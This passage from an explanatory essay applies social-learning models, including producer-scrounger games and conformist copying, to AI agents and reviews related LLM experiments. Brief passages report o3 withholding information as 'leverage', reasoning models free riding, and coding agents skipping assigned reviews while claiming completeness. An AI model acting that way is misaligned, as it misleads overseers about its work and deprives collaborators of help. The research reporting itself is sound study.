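Learning individually first also raised the average in this model. However, an agent that starts from scratch can't build on what earlier generations knew, so knowledge does not accumulate.

### An AI system as the teacher

Collins and colleagues tested several of these ideas in a simulation of people who learn from an AI system. They did not measure how real people or AI systems behave. The simulation has 1,000 people, and at each step there is a 1% chance that the world changes and makes everyone's behaviour wrong. People who behave correctly survive a step with probability 0.93, and the others with probability 0.85. Individual learning succeeds 66% of the time, and a 5% penalty reduces this to 62.7%.

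With individual learning alone, about 0.58 of the population behaves correctly and survives each step (0.627 × 0.93). Adding the AI system leaves this figure at 0.58 at equilibrium. In Rogers' model, copying makes the population wrong more often but leaves its payoff the same. That can't happen here, because the penalty for individual learning is a lower chance of success, so two ways of learning with the same payoff are right equally often.

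Collins and colleagues first let simulated people choose when to consult the AI system, by making it unavailable whenever they could expect to do better by learning for themselves. People relied on it much less, but the equilibrium did not change. In the calendar example, choosing when to copy raised the average by almost 3 points because each agent knew whether its own week was quiet or busy. The simulated people all had the same chance of learning successfully, so the rule could only compare averages, and the population was already moving toward whichever method did better on average.

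Letting people override the AI system's output raised the equilibrium at all three rates of change that Collins and colleagues tried, although the gain was smaller when the world changed very often. People consulted the system first and learned for themselves if its answer failed, which is critical copying. If both methods succeed 62.7% of the time, the formula gives a combined success rate of 86%. In a population, the rate can climb further as the AI system learns from people who are right more often.

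They connect this result with Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people overseeing certain AI systems be able to override the output. But people in the simulation can always tell when an answer has failed, and a legal power to override does not give anyone that knowledge.

An AI system might also learn about the world directly, for instance by running code or taking physical action. In the simulation, this substantially improved the population's knowledge when the system's learning took few resources and usually succeeded, whether or not people checked what they copied. When its learning took few resources but often failed, the system kept acquiring wrong answers and passing them on. The population then did worse, unless people were already checking what they copied.

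Collins and colleagues also modelled loss of skill. Each time a person learned from the AI system, their chance of learning successfully on their own fell by a tenth, so seven consultations would more than halve it. With this loss, the equilibrium dropped below the level that critical copying had reached without it.

It stayed high when people could also learn from each other, which took more effort but didn't damage their skills. Over time, the population came to prefer human teachers. This correction seems plausible in the model because people who consult the AI system lose the skill themselves. When copying makes everyone's information older, most of the harm falls on others, so the copier doesn't have the same reason to stop. Real people, though, may not notice they are losing a skill.

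### Assigning each learner a source

*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor et al., 2025) extends this simulation to three AI systems. One matched the average of the people who had copied in the previous step, another matched those who had learned individually, and the third matched everyone. When people learned from randomly chosen sources, the equilibrium was 0.578, almost the same as with individual learning alone. The equilibrium rose to 0.926 when a central program, the orchestrator, tracked how well each source was doing and assigned one to each learner. It rose even though, in that condition, people could copy only from others close to them in the population and one AI system was always unavailable.

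If the survival rates were the same as in the original simulation, the highest possible figure is 0.93, so almost everyone must have been right almost all the time. Bhatt and colleagues call their simulations coarse, and an orchestrator in a real organisation would rarely have such good information. To know which sources are doing well, someone has to find out which answers were right. Orchestration still requires recognising bad copies, though it may let many learners benefit from one set of records.

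Bhatt and colleagues also show that assigning sources helps only if the sources differ in performance or cost. In their experiment, participants answered mathematics questions at three levels of difficulty and could hand a question to a language model or to a "human agent" with the accuracy of an average participant. People without help had been right about 60% of the time. With both helpers available but no advice about when to use them, participants were right 58% of the time.

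Advice on which helper to use, if any, raised accuracy to about 61%. Accuracy rose to 65.2% when participants also had to hand over the next question at the same level after getting one wrong themselves. These gains are far smaller than those in the simulation, partly because the two helpers were similar. Sending each level of question to the better helper would give about 62% correct answers, compared with 56% for choosing a helper at random.

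### How often a shared AI system should update

With people already copying critically, Collins and colleagues also varied how often the AI system updated to match the population. Infrequent updates made the population's knowledge worse, especially when the world changed quickly. Above a certain frequency, more updates made little difference, so a developer could save money by updating only that often.

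*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about speed, using a mathematical model that likewise contains no measurements of real systems. Each person makes one imperfect observation of an unknown quantity, then repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them. An AI aggregator forms its own weighted average of everyone's opinions, and people give its output some weight as well. Everyone eventually agrees, and the question is how close their consensus comes to the plain average of all the original observations, which is the best estimate available.

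People tend to listen to others like themselves, and this distorts the consensus. Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority group, and two people are five times as likely to be connected if they belong to the same group. The majority makes up 67% of the population, so its observations should have 67% of the influence on the consensus, but without an AI system they have 76%.

The next case adds an aggregator that gives every person equal weight in training, and everyone gives its output a weight of 20%. By the paper's formula, the majority's influence falls to 72% if the aggregator replaces 90% of its previous output in each round. If it replaces only 10%, the influence falls to 69%, which is closer to the ideal. The aggregator's first output comes directly from the original observations, before people have influenced each other. A slow aggregator preserves more of that output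 instead of quickly replacing it with opinions that the network and the aggregator itself have already distorted.

Slow updating can be worse than fast updating, because it also preserves a bad first output. If 90% of the training weight goes to the majority, the majority's influence is 81% with the fast aggregator and 86% with the slow one, and both are worse than having no aggregator.

Acemoglu and colleagues' main result applies to a designer who does not know exactly how divided the population is or how much each group relies on the AI system. If the aggregator updates more slowly than a certain threshold, a range of training weights will improve the consensus in every case considered, but essentially no weights will do so if it updates faster. A fast aggregator can still improve the consensus, as it does in the example with equal weights, but the designer can't rely on it to do so.

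They also compare one global aggregator with several local ones, each trained on the people who have first-hand information about a particular topic. The local aggregators improved the consensus on every topic compared with having none. Replacing them with a global aggregator made the consensus worse on at least one topic. For this result, they assume that each local aggregator has more influence on the informed group than on others.

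The two models differ on update speed because they make different assumptions about where new information comes from. In the simulation by Collins and colleagues, the world keeps changing and people keep learning about it for themselves, so each update can add new information, and an AI system that updates slowly gives outdated answers. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the truth never changes and nobody observes anything after the start. Later updates contain only opinions that people have already shared, including some that came from the AI system.

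Real AI systems are probably somewhere in between. Updating them often should help with a subject like software documentation if people still test the software and write down what they find. It would help less if most of the new text were earlier AI answers that nobody had tested.

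## The producer-scrounger game: who pays for finding out

In the models so far, an agent loses nothing when others copy it. A calendar agent that has found the working procedure earns its 10 points no matter how many others adopt it. But a bird that has found a patch of seeds is worse off when its flock arrives, because the others eat some of the seeds.

Biologists study the bird's situation with the *producer-scrounger game*, which Barnard and Sibly described in 1981 and applied to captive house sparrows. A *producer* searches for food. A *scrounger* watches for food that other animals have found and takes a share. An animal can switch between the two, but it can't do both at once.

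### The equilibrium share of producers

Suppose a group has G members and a share p of them are producers. Each find contains F items of food. The producer eats a items before anyone else arrives, and this head start is the *finder's share* (some biologists use the term for the fraction a/F instead). The producer and all the scroungers then divide the remaining F − a items equally. There are (1 − p)G scroungers, so each animal gets

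(F − a) / (1 + (1 − p)G)

If each producer makes one find an hour, its hourly payoff is

a + (F − a) / (1 + (1 − p)G)

A scrounger gets no finder's share, but it eats from the finds of all pG producers. Its hourly payoff is

pG(F − a) / (1 + (1 − p)G)

At equilibrium the two payoffs are equal. Multiplying both by 1 + (1 − p)G gives

a + (1 − p)aG + F − a = pG(F − a)

The term −paG appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves F + aG = pGF, and therefore

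p = a/F + 1/G

If this comes to 1 or more, everyone searches. The formula goes back to work by Vickery and colleagues in 1991.

In a group of ten, with finds of 20 items and a finder's share of 5, 35% of the group produces at equilibrium. A producer eats 5 items alone and 2 more after the scroungers arrive, for a total of 7 an hour. A scrounger eats 2 items from each of 3.5 finds, which is also 7. If the finder's share falls to 1 item, only 15% produce and everyone gets 3 items an hour.

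If all ten had searched, each would have eaten 20 items an hour, assuming that food doesn't run out and searchers don't get in each other's way. Scrounging therefore reduces the group's food by 65% in one case and 85% in the other. This is worse than Rogers' paradox, in which copying leaves the average payoff unchanged.

The formula also gives a smaller share of producers in larger groups, because each find attracts more scroungers. With a finder's share of 5, the share of producers drops from 35% in a group of ten to 27% in a group of 50. This assumes that the group exploits one find at a time. Dubois and Richard-Dionne (2020), in *Consequences of multiple simultaneous opportunities to exploit others' efforts on free riding*, showed that when an average of k finds are open at once, the share of producers is a/F + k/G. Scroungers then have to spread out, which leaves more for each producer.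 With two finds open in the group of ten, 45% would produce. If a producer's chance of finding food doesn't depend on how many others are searching, the number of open finds grows in proportion to group size, and group size no longer affects the share of producers.

### Food and facts

Economists call a good *rival* if one person's use leaves less for others. Food is rival, so scroungers harm producers directly. Facts are *non-rival* because using them doesn't use them up, so copiers harm nobody directly, although they add no new facts.

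The two often occur together in nature. In *Information use and resource competition*, Lee, Ounsley and colleagues (2016) treat scrounging as using social information about where food is. The information is non-rival, but it becomes outdated as the animals that use it empty the patch. In Rogers' model, information becomes outdated only when the environment changes.

Verification by AI agents can be of either kind, depending on what an agent gains from a successful test. Suppose a company awards 20 points for each faulty entry that agents find in a shared memory. The first agent to report a fault gets 5 points and splits the other 15 equally with every agent that files a confirmation the same day. An agent can spend its time testing entries or watching for reports to confirm. With ten agents, this matches the example above, so 35% of them would test at equilibrium and the rest would file confirmations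 without testing anything. If the first reporter kept all 20 points, every agent would test, unless agents could read each other's test logs and report a fault before the agent that found it.

The calendar agents' test results are non-rival. Suppose one agent makes a trial booking and posts the result at once, so that all hundred can use it that week. If the last test was a week ago, the old result has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, so a new test is worth 1 point to each agent. The group gains 100 points and the tester loses 4, for a net gain of 96. But the tester itself gains only 1 point from the result, so it ends up 3 points worse off than if it had not tested.

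An agent that considered only its own booking that week would wait eight weeks to test, until the old result was more than 40% likely to be wrong, even if it knew that nobody else would test. This is *free riding*, or benefiting from something without contributing to it. Using the result takes nothing from the tester, but the group still tests far less than would be worthwhile.

Most checking of shared lessons seems closer to the calendar case, since a skill file works just as well for its author when others download it. The producer-scrounger game applies when whoever reports a result gets something scarce, such as credit or a reward. In that game, keeping rivals away from a find for longer encourages searching. A calendar agent has no rivals to keep away, so the company would have to assign the test to someone or pay for it.

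### Producers and scroungers in the wild

Aplin and Morand-Ferron (2017), in *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds*, studied the game among electronically tagged great tits in an English wood. In each of five subpopulations, they trained two males to open a puzzle box by sliding its door, then released them and put out three such boxes for 20 days. Each box held about 500 mealworms, and other birds soon learned to open it. The door stayed open for a second after the solver left, and the box recorded a visit by another bird within that second as scrounging.

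The boxes recorded 176,107 successful visits over three winters. Scrounging accounted for about a third of them in the first winter and about a quarter in the other two. Nearly all regular visitors both produced and scrounged, but they fell into two groups. In the first winter, one group scrounged on an average of 27% of their visits and the other on 86%.

These roles were fairly stable, even though the birds had no access to the boxes for 9 to 12 months between winters. All 88 producers seen again in a later winter were still producers, while just over half of 72 scroungers had become producers. The equilibrium formula determines the overall mix of roles, but not whether individuals specialise. In this study, birds that arrived late or learned slowly were more likely to scrounge. Aplin and Morand-Ferron suggest that practice makes each role more rewarding for birds already in it.

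Scroungers made up a larger share of the larger, denser subpopulations. This direction agrees with the formula, but if G is the size of a subpopulation, the formula can't explain much of the difference, because subpopulations ranged from 40 to 102 birds and 1/G changes by only about 0.015 over that range. Flock size may matter more. Flocks averaged about eight birds, and birds that fed in larger flocks scrounged more. Aplin and Morand-Ferron think the most likely reason is that sociable birds have more chances to scrounge.

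The study is weaker evidence about whether scrounging harms the solver. Scroungers sometimes displaced the solver, but a scrounger that came in afterwards took a worm from a box that still held hundreds.

### Free riding and withholding by language models

Researchers have used the *public goods game*, in which each player decides how much to give to a shared pool, to test whether language models free ride. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents running the same model play it for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could put any number of them in the pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the agents, regardless of what each had given.

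When all seven agents share one pool, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. Each agent therefore does best by keeping everything, even though each would end up with 32 tokens if they all gave everything and 20 if they all gave nothing. Agents could also choose between a group that let members pay to reward or punish each other and one that didn't.

The researchers classed a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free riding. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did this 69% of the time, and o1-preview did it 51% of the time. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, which lack this training, never did. o3-mini also reasons at length, but it free rode 30% of the time at its high setting and never at its medium setting. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its high setting come from one run each.

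All of these models are now old. The prompts also gave the agents no goal, so they could treat the game as a contest for their own tokens.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten agents running the same model to maximise the group's revenue over 20 rounds of tasks. Each task required pieces of information that other agents held. Agents kept any piece they sent, so they gave up nothing by helping. A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting every missing piece, answering every request and submitting every finished task. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 79% of that total, o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%.

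To separate unwillingness from inability, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered all requests, o3 reached 95% of the optimum, so it could do the rest of the task. When a program made the requests and o3 answered them, it reached 15%. In its private reasoning, o3 often described information as leverage or a bargaining chip. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled its output, to about half the optimum.

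The evidence of withholding is less clear for o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary condition but reached only 17% of the optimum when a program made the requests. The program may have changed o3-mini's behavior, for example by flooding it with messages.

Neither experiment directly tests free riding on verification. In the public goods game, contributing produces tokens at a known rate, and no agent finds anything out. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, the agents together already hold all the information they need. Withholding it is not free riding in the usual sense because it saves the agent no effort, whereas leaving a test to others does. An agent that leaves a test to others may also end up relying on a test that nobody ran.

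### Closer tests

In a discovery game from *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten agents running a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, could take a safe payoff of 10 or explore an unknown option whose value, once found, was the same for everyone. Letting agents see more of each other's past choices raised the group's payoff in this game but lowered it in a public goods game. Ilami and Heydari attribute this to agents imitating whatever is common, which was exploring in the discovery game and giving little in the public goods game. But exploring yielded 24 minus a cost of 8, a net 16 compared with the safe 10, so an agent had good reason to explore even if nobody else benefited.

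*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) comes closer to the question of which agents use their resources to find things out. Ten agents, each rewarded only for its own results, chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. Each had a fixed budget of tokens (the units of text a model processes) per round. In some groups, an agent could use part of its budget to see what another agent had chosen and earned. A simple algorithm did better when it could look at others. None of the three language models gained a clear advantage over agents learning alone with the same total number of tokens.

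The copied choices were usually good. In 93% of comparable cases, the option a GPT-OSS-20B agent copied was better than anything it had found for itself. But groups whose members could observe each other settled on those options and tried fewer of the others. This resembles Rogers' account more than the producer-scrounger game, because copying an option didn't reduce its payoff. It is also doubtful that the agents were free riding to save effort, since two of the three models used more tokens when they could observe others. This was partly because they reasoned at length about whom to copy, and they sometimes ran out of tokens before acting. When the researchers forced agents to search independently in 15% of cases, GPT-OSS-20B's groups tried more options, but observing others still brought no reliable advantage.

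Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied checking itself in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight coders. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a limit on treatment costs, and no program could meet both. Programs built by a single agent caught an average of 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than those built by teams, though the gap varied greatly between models.

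Teams tested the assembled program on real data less often. Adjusting for whether any agent had run such a test reduced the gap from 24 points to 18. Adjusting also for whether an agent had noticed the missed cases and tried to fix the problem reduced it to 4. So the lack of testing accounts for about a quarter of the gap, and most of the rest seems to come from what agents did with the problems they found. These statistical adjustments rely on another model's reading of the transcripts, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that varied testing directly.

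The agents shared a goal and none of them gained by skipping a test, though the teams' behaviour looks like free riding from outside. The manager had given each coder one part of the program and assigned nobody to test the whole. When the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, teams tested more and caught more cases. Rewarding agents for checking might do little for a team like this if each agent still regards the check as outside its job.

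*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested whether a model becomes careless when it expects someone else to correct its mistakes. Three models were given logic problems, each with a wrong suggested answer, and in some conditions were told that an auditor would check the result. Announcing one auditor changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and test set. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%.

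Larger falls were common when the prompt described two or more auditors, but in those prompts the auditors had also all agreed on the wrong answer. The models may have been deferring to a majority rather than leaving the work to others. Shehata and Li also measured mainly whether answers were right, and a model whose first attempt is usually correct can check less without making more mistakes.

No published experiment seems to test free riding on verification directly. In such a test, checking would lower the payoff of the agent that does it, every agent could use the result, and only the number of other agents able to check would vary. Experimenters would count checks as well as correct answers, and compare each group with the same agents working alone.

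The comparison with agents working alone matters because those agents vary greatly in how much they check. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that agents tried to verify a finished solution 99.5% of the time in *Terminal-Bench* style tasks, which are done through a computer's command line. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files assigned for review in 68% of runs. In most of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files. An agent in a group may therefore skip a check for reasons unrelated to the other agents.

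## Conformist copying: following the majority more than its size warrants

In Rogers' model, a copier imitates one agent chosen at random. An agent that can see many others might instead use *conformist copying*, which means adopting the majority's behaviour with a probability greater than the majority's share. If 60 of the hundred calendar agents use procedure A, an agent that copies one at random adopts A with probability 0.6, while a conformist copier adopts it with a higher probability.

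Boyd and Richerson gave the standard formula in 1985. If x is the share of agents showing a behaviour and D is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1, then the share after a round of copying is

x′ = x + D x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

The formula follows if each agent looks at three others. When all three agree, the agent copies them. When they split two to one, it copies the majority with probability (2 + D)/3. If D is 0, this probability is 2/3, the same as for copying one of the three at random, which leaves the shares unchanged on average. If D is 1, the agent always follows the majority.

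For x = 0.6 and D = 1, the change is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048, so the share using A rises from 60% to 64.8%. With D = 0.5, it would rise to 62.4%. If agents keep copying at full strength, the share then rises to 72%, 80%, 90% and 97%. These changes don't depend on whether A works, so if B were the working procedure, the 40% share using it would still shrink.

### Copying and going along

An agent can also go along with a group while privately disagreeing. Psychologists call this *normative* conformity and distinguish it from *informational* conformity, in which the agent treats others' answers as evidence.

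In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for the normative kind by having six language models vote on which fruit to display in a room, a question with no right answer. Each model's prompt assigned it a preference and said that its peers wanted the other fruit. Four of the six switched to their peers' choice more often when the ballot carried their names than when it was anonymous. A fifth model did so when the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluations. The peers' opinions were the same either way, so their value as evidence can't explain the difference.

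In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), 16 of the 20 agents in each group had instructions to object privately to a policy. During the group discussion, between 64% and 94% of these objectors, depending on the model, made supportive or neutral statements. Their prompts included an instruction to fit in and a suggestion that everyone else agreed. With both removed, the range was still 52% to 92%. However, the agents were playing assigned roles, and a neutral statement is weak evidence of conformity.

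The distinction matters for anyone trying to recover what a group knows. A secret ballot might bring out an agent's own answer if it is only going along with the majority, but not if it has copied the majority and has no separate answer to give.

### When the majority is worth following

Suppose a trial booking gives the right answer 60% of the time, and each agent's errors are independent of the others'. An agent that copies one tester is right 60% of the time, one that follows the majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, and one that follows the majority of all hundred is right about 98% of the time. This benefit depends on the errors being independent, and it can disappear when agents choose in sequence and each copies earlier choices.

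Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, asked why genetically similar people in similar environments behave so differently. They modelled environments that vary across time and place, and found that natural selection favours conformist copying under a wide range of conditions. If the environment has been stable for long enough, the most common behaviour is more likely to be right than any one agent's. Copying it is especially useful to newcomers, since most locals already do what works locally. Conformity also keeps groups different, because a behaviour that arrives with a few migrants starts out in the minority, and conformists are unlikely to copy it.

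A correct new behaviour has the same difficulty. If 10% of agents have discovered it, random copying keeps it at 10% on average, but conformist copying with D at 1 cuts it to 2.8% in one round. It can then spread only if enough agents keep rediscovering it for themselves.

The formula shows how many are enough. Let s be the share of agents that learn individually and always find the right behaviour, while the rest copy. After the environment switches, the copiers stay with the old behaviour indefinitely if

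s / (1 − s) < D/8

With D at 1, this happens whenever fewer than one agent in nine learns individually. At the equilibrium of the calendar example, six agents in a hundred test. If the other 94 each followed the majority of three, only seven or eight agents would be right after a switch, and that number would not rise until the provider switched back. With random copying, more than half would be right by the twelfth week. In the worked example of Rogers' model, 12% learn individually, which is just above the threshold, so the population recovers, but the majority is wrong for 21 generations instead of five.

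These figures hold s fixed. In practice, agents might start testing once copying began to go badly, if they could tell that it had.

### Whether natural selection favours conformity

Later theorists agreed that conformity slows adaptation but disagreed about how much of it natural selection would produce. Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2022) summarise the dispute in *The experimental evolution of human culture*. A 2012 model by Nakahashi and colleagues supported Henrich and Boyd's conclusion. Whitehead and Richerson showed in 2009 that selection could favour conformity so strongly that populations collapse when the environment changes. Others, including Kandler and Laland, argued that conformity would have to be weak to be useful, so that rare but better behaviours could still spread.

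These results are less contradictory than they look. In stable periods, conformists do better than random copiers, so conformity spreads and individual learners become scarce. Conformity does its damage later, when the environment changes and hardly anybody is finding out what now works. The results disagree mainly about how strong conformity becomes before then, which depends on how often the environment changes. The threshold above shows why that strength matters. With D at 0.2 instead of 1, three testers in a hundred would be enough to switch the population to the behavior that now works.

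### An experiment with 4,800 people

Morgan and colleagues tested how strongly people conform by putting them into evolutionary simulations. Each of the 180 simulations had 40 generations of 40 agents, and a human participant made each agent's decision. The 4,800 participants each took part in several simulations, judging whether a set of 80 dots contained more blue or more yellow. The right answer switched every ten generations.

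A simulated gene determined what a participant saw. Individual learners saw the dots for one second, which was long enough for participants in a pilot test to be right more than 95% of the time. Copiers saw only what earlier participants had decided. Agents with higher payoffs had more offspring, and individual learning reduced the payoff, so the number of copiers could rise and fall as in Rogers' model.

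The researchers varied how many earlier decisions copiers saw. In two of the five conditions, copiers could also give up 0.15 points to look at the dots, when a right answer earned 1 point. The table shows how often copiers who did not look were right.

| What copiers saw | Right just after a switch | Right long after a switch |
|---|---|---|
| One predecessor | 29% | 70% |
| Forty predecessors | 11% | 90% |
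| 120 predecessors from three generations | 11% | 89% |
| Forty predecessors, with the option to look | 19% | 93% |
| 120 predecessors, with the option to look | 21% | 93% |

Seeing forty predecessors helped while the world was stable because one mistaken answer among the forty made little difference. Participants who saw one predecessor gave the opposite answer about 14% of the time, and the next generation might copy that answer.

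Just after a switch, those same copiers did worse, partly because almost everyone before them had agreed on what was now the wrong answer. The effect of conformity itself is clearer one generation later. About a quarter of the agents were individual learners, so by a rough calculation a third of the previous generation had given the new right answer. A participant who copied one of the forty at random would have been right about a third of the time, but the copiers were right only 18% of the time, even though they knew that the world could change.

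They then recovered quickly, reaching 68% in the following generation, probably in large part because of the simulated gene. Copiers left so few offspring after a switch that their share of the population fell by 46 percentage points within two generations, and the individual learners who replaced them soon made the right answer the majority view. Groups of software agents would recover this way only if somebody noticed the failures and changed how the agents learn.

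Copiers who saw decisions from three generations recovered more slowly after a switch, and were right only about 31% of the time two generations later. They gave decisions from three generations back almost as much weight as the latest ones, so outdated answers influenced them for longer.

The option to look at the dots is a form of critical copying, and it helped. Copiers who saw forty predecessors improved by 25 points in the first generation after a switch, compared with 7 points when nobody could look. But people rarely looked when they most needed to. In the generation that first faced the changed conditions, the typical participant looked only 1% or 2% of the time, because the predecessors were nearly unanimous and there was no sign that the majority was out of date. This rose to as much as 15% a generation later, when the predecessors visibly disagreed.

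Around 5% of participants went against the majority more often than not. This usually lost them points, since the majority was usually right, but it kept the other answer available for when the majority was wrong.

The number of predecessors may not explain the whole difference between participants who saw one predecessor and those who saw forty, because only those who saw forty knew that the world could change. The task also gave copiers no way to see who had been successful. In real life, that information might draw them toward the new behaviour sooner.

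### Language models that can see a majority

In most experiments on language models, the model sees several peers that all give the same answer. An agent that copies a random peer would adopt a unanimous answer just as surely as a conformist would. These experiments therefore measure how much weight a model gives its peers, but don't show whether it follows a majority more than the majority's size warrants.

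De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, did measure this. They told a model what every other agent in a group supported, asked which of two opinions it supported, and varied the size of the majority. For nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, they could describe the probability of choosing opinion A by

P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

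Here m is the share supporting A minus the share supporting B, h is the model's own lean toward A, and β is how strongly the majority influences the model. For a model with no lean (h = 0), β = 1 is the same as random copying when the group is nearly evenly split, and a higher β means conformist copying. At β = 2, such a model chooses A 69% of the time when 60% of the group supports A.

When β is above 1, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members lean against. Suppose β is 2 and each agent would choose A 70% of the time if the others were evenly split. A group that starts evenly split moves to A. But if nearly everyone starts by supporting B, the formula predicts that about 93% will keep supporting it.

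De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap Gemma 3 27B in this way. The share was about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. Simulations that started from the disfavoured opinion mostly stayed there when the formula predicted they would. Temporary pressure could also have a permanent effect. In one case, the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50, and the group kept the new opinion after those agents were removed.

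The agents in this set-up had little to go on besides the majority. They did not remember their own earlier opinions, had no arguments to consider, and chose between positions such as digital privacy and national surveillance, which they could not check against any fact. Agents with a testable question might be much harder to trap in the majority's position.

### Difficulty and group identity

Models rely on their peers more when a question is hard for them. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) asked models which of two colours matched a third, after showing them other participants' wrong answers. As the colours became harder to tell apart, the model they studied in most detail followed the wrong answers more often, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between difficulty and conformity.

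Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found the same with 23 open-weight models and ordinary test questions. When four peers agreed on a wrong answer, models switched from a right answer to that one on 22.8% of general-knowledge questions, 54.8% of hard science questions and 71.0% of questions about obscure facts. Across 57 school and university subjects, conformity was highest where the models' own accuracy was lowest. Model size did not predict how much a model conformed.

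The newest models also conform, at least when several answers are plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, had six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini families fill a blank in a sentence, a hundred times each, then told the models that other participants had all chosen a different word. With ten participants, the share of answers using that word rose by an average of 49 percentage points if the model sometimes chose the word unprompted. The share rose by 30 points if the model had never chosen the word but it was close in meaning, and did not rise if the word was distant in meaning. Five participants had nearly the same effect as ten.

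Relying on others when unsure is reasonable if they know more. But agents that run similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so an agent may be most likely to follow its peers on the questions where they are most likely to share its error.

Conformity also depends on who the peers appear to be. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 open-weight models saw seven peers give the same wrong answer. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers were unlabelled, 16.4% when they were labelled as the same model family, and 6.9% when they were labelled as another family. Only the drop for another family was statistically significant. Arbitrary labels had a similar effect, with 16.4% for peers in the model's own colour group and 4.2% for those in the other. The labels carried no information about who was right, so the lower figures do not reflect better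 judgement. When the models reasoned before answering, conformity to unlabelled peers halved and most of the differences between groups disappeared.

### Wrong majorities and right ones

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found that agreement among peers misled four small open-weight models more than it corrected them. When six peers agreed on a wrong answer, models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, compared with 15.6% when the peers were divided, an increase of 47 points. When all six gave the right answer, models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7% when the peers were divided, an increase of only 19 points.

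Part of this gap comes from how the comparison was set up. In the divided group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had the most support. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder. Hussain and Nielbo's models showed the opposite pattern on general-knowledge questions, correcting about 60% of their wrong answers when peers were right and giving up about 25% of their right ones when peers were wrong. Wrong majorities can clearly mislead models, but they do not always have more influence than right ones.

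*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, raises the more basic objection that most LLM conformity occurs even when no speaker is identified. Six small models answered a question, then saw a wrong answer, "The answer is B", repeated six times with no indication of who had written it. They abandoned 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered the figure to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%.

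Most of the effect in these models therefore comes from the repeated text, not from any sense of belonging to a group. The unattributed lines also corrected 63.1% of wrong answers when they stated the right answer, so repetition here was about as good at correcting models as at misleading them.

This objection changes the explanation for the copying more than it changes the danger. An agent that adopts an answer because the text keeps repeating it is still copying without testing the answer. It may also be unable to tell six independent findings from one finding repeated six times. In a related test on two of the models, a single unattributed line changed more answers than a single named speaker did, so removing the names from what agents read would probably not stop them from copying it.

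### The price of standing firm

Developers can instruct a model to resist its peers, but it then also learns less from them. Hussain and Nielbo measured both effects for six methods. On general-knowledge questions, the strongest published prompt, Reflection, helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers when peers were wrong, but models also corrected 15.3 points fewer of their wrong answers when peers were right. The prompt therefore increases accuracy only if the model is right in at least two-thirds of the disagreements where either it or the group is right.

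The other instructions for an immediate answer had the same drawback, including one that Hussain and Nielbo wrote to avoid it. An instruction can make a model rely more on its own answer or on its peers' answers, but it gives the model no new evidence about which is right.

Reasoning through the question before answering did provide such evidence, but only in subjects where the models could work out the answer, such as mathematics and the physical sciences. In those subjects, reasoning led models to keep 7.2 percentage points more of their right answers and correct 9.6 points more of their wrong ones. In subjects that depend on recall, it made no clear difference to either. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up the answer or running a tool would help in those subjects too, but they did not test this.

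## Information cascades: how early choices decide for everyone

A group can settle on the wrong answer even if every member weighs the evidence correctly. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently showed this. In both models, agents choose one after another. An agent may have private evidence, called a *signal*, which can be wrong. It sees what earlier agents chose, but not their signals. An *information cascade* begins when earlier choices outweigh any signal an agent might have, so that it does best to follow them.

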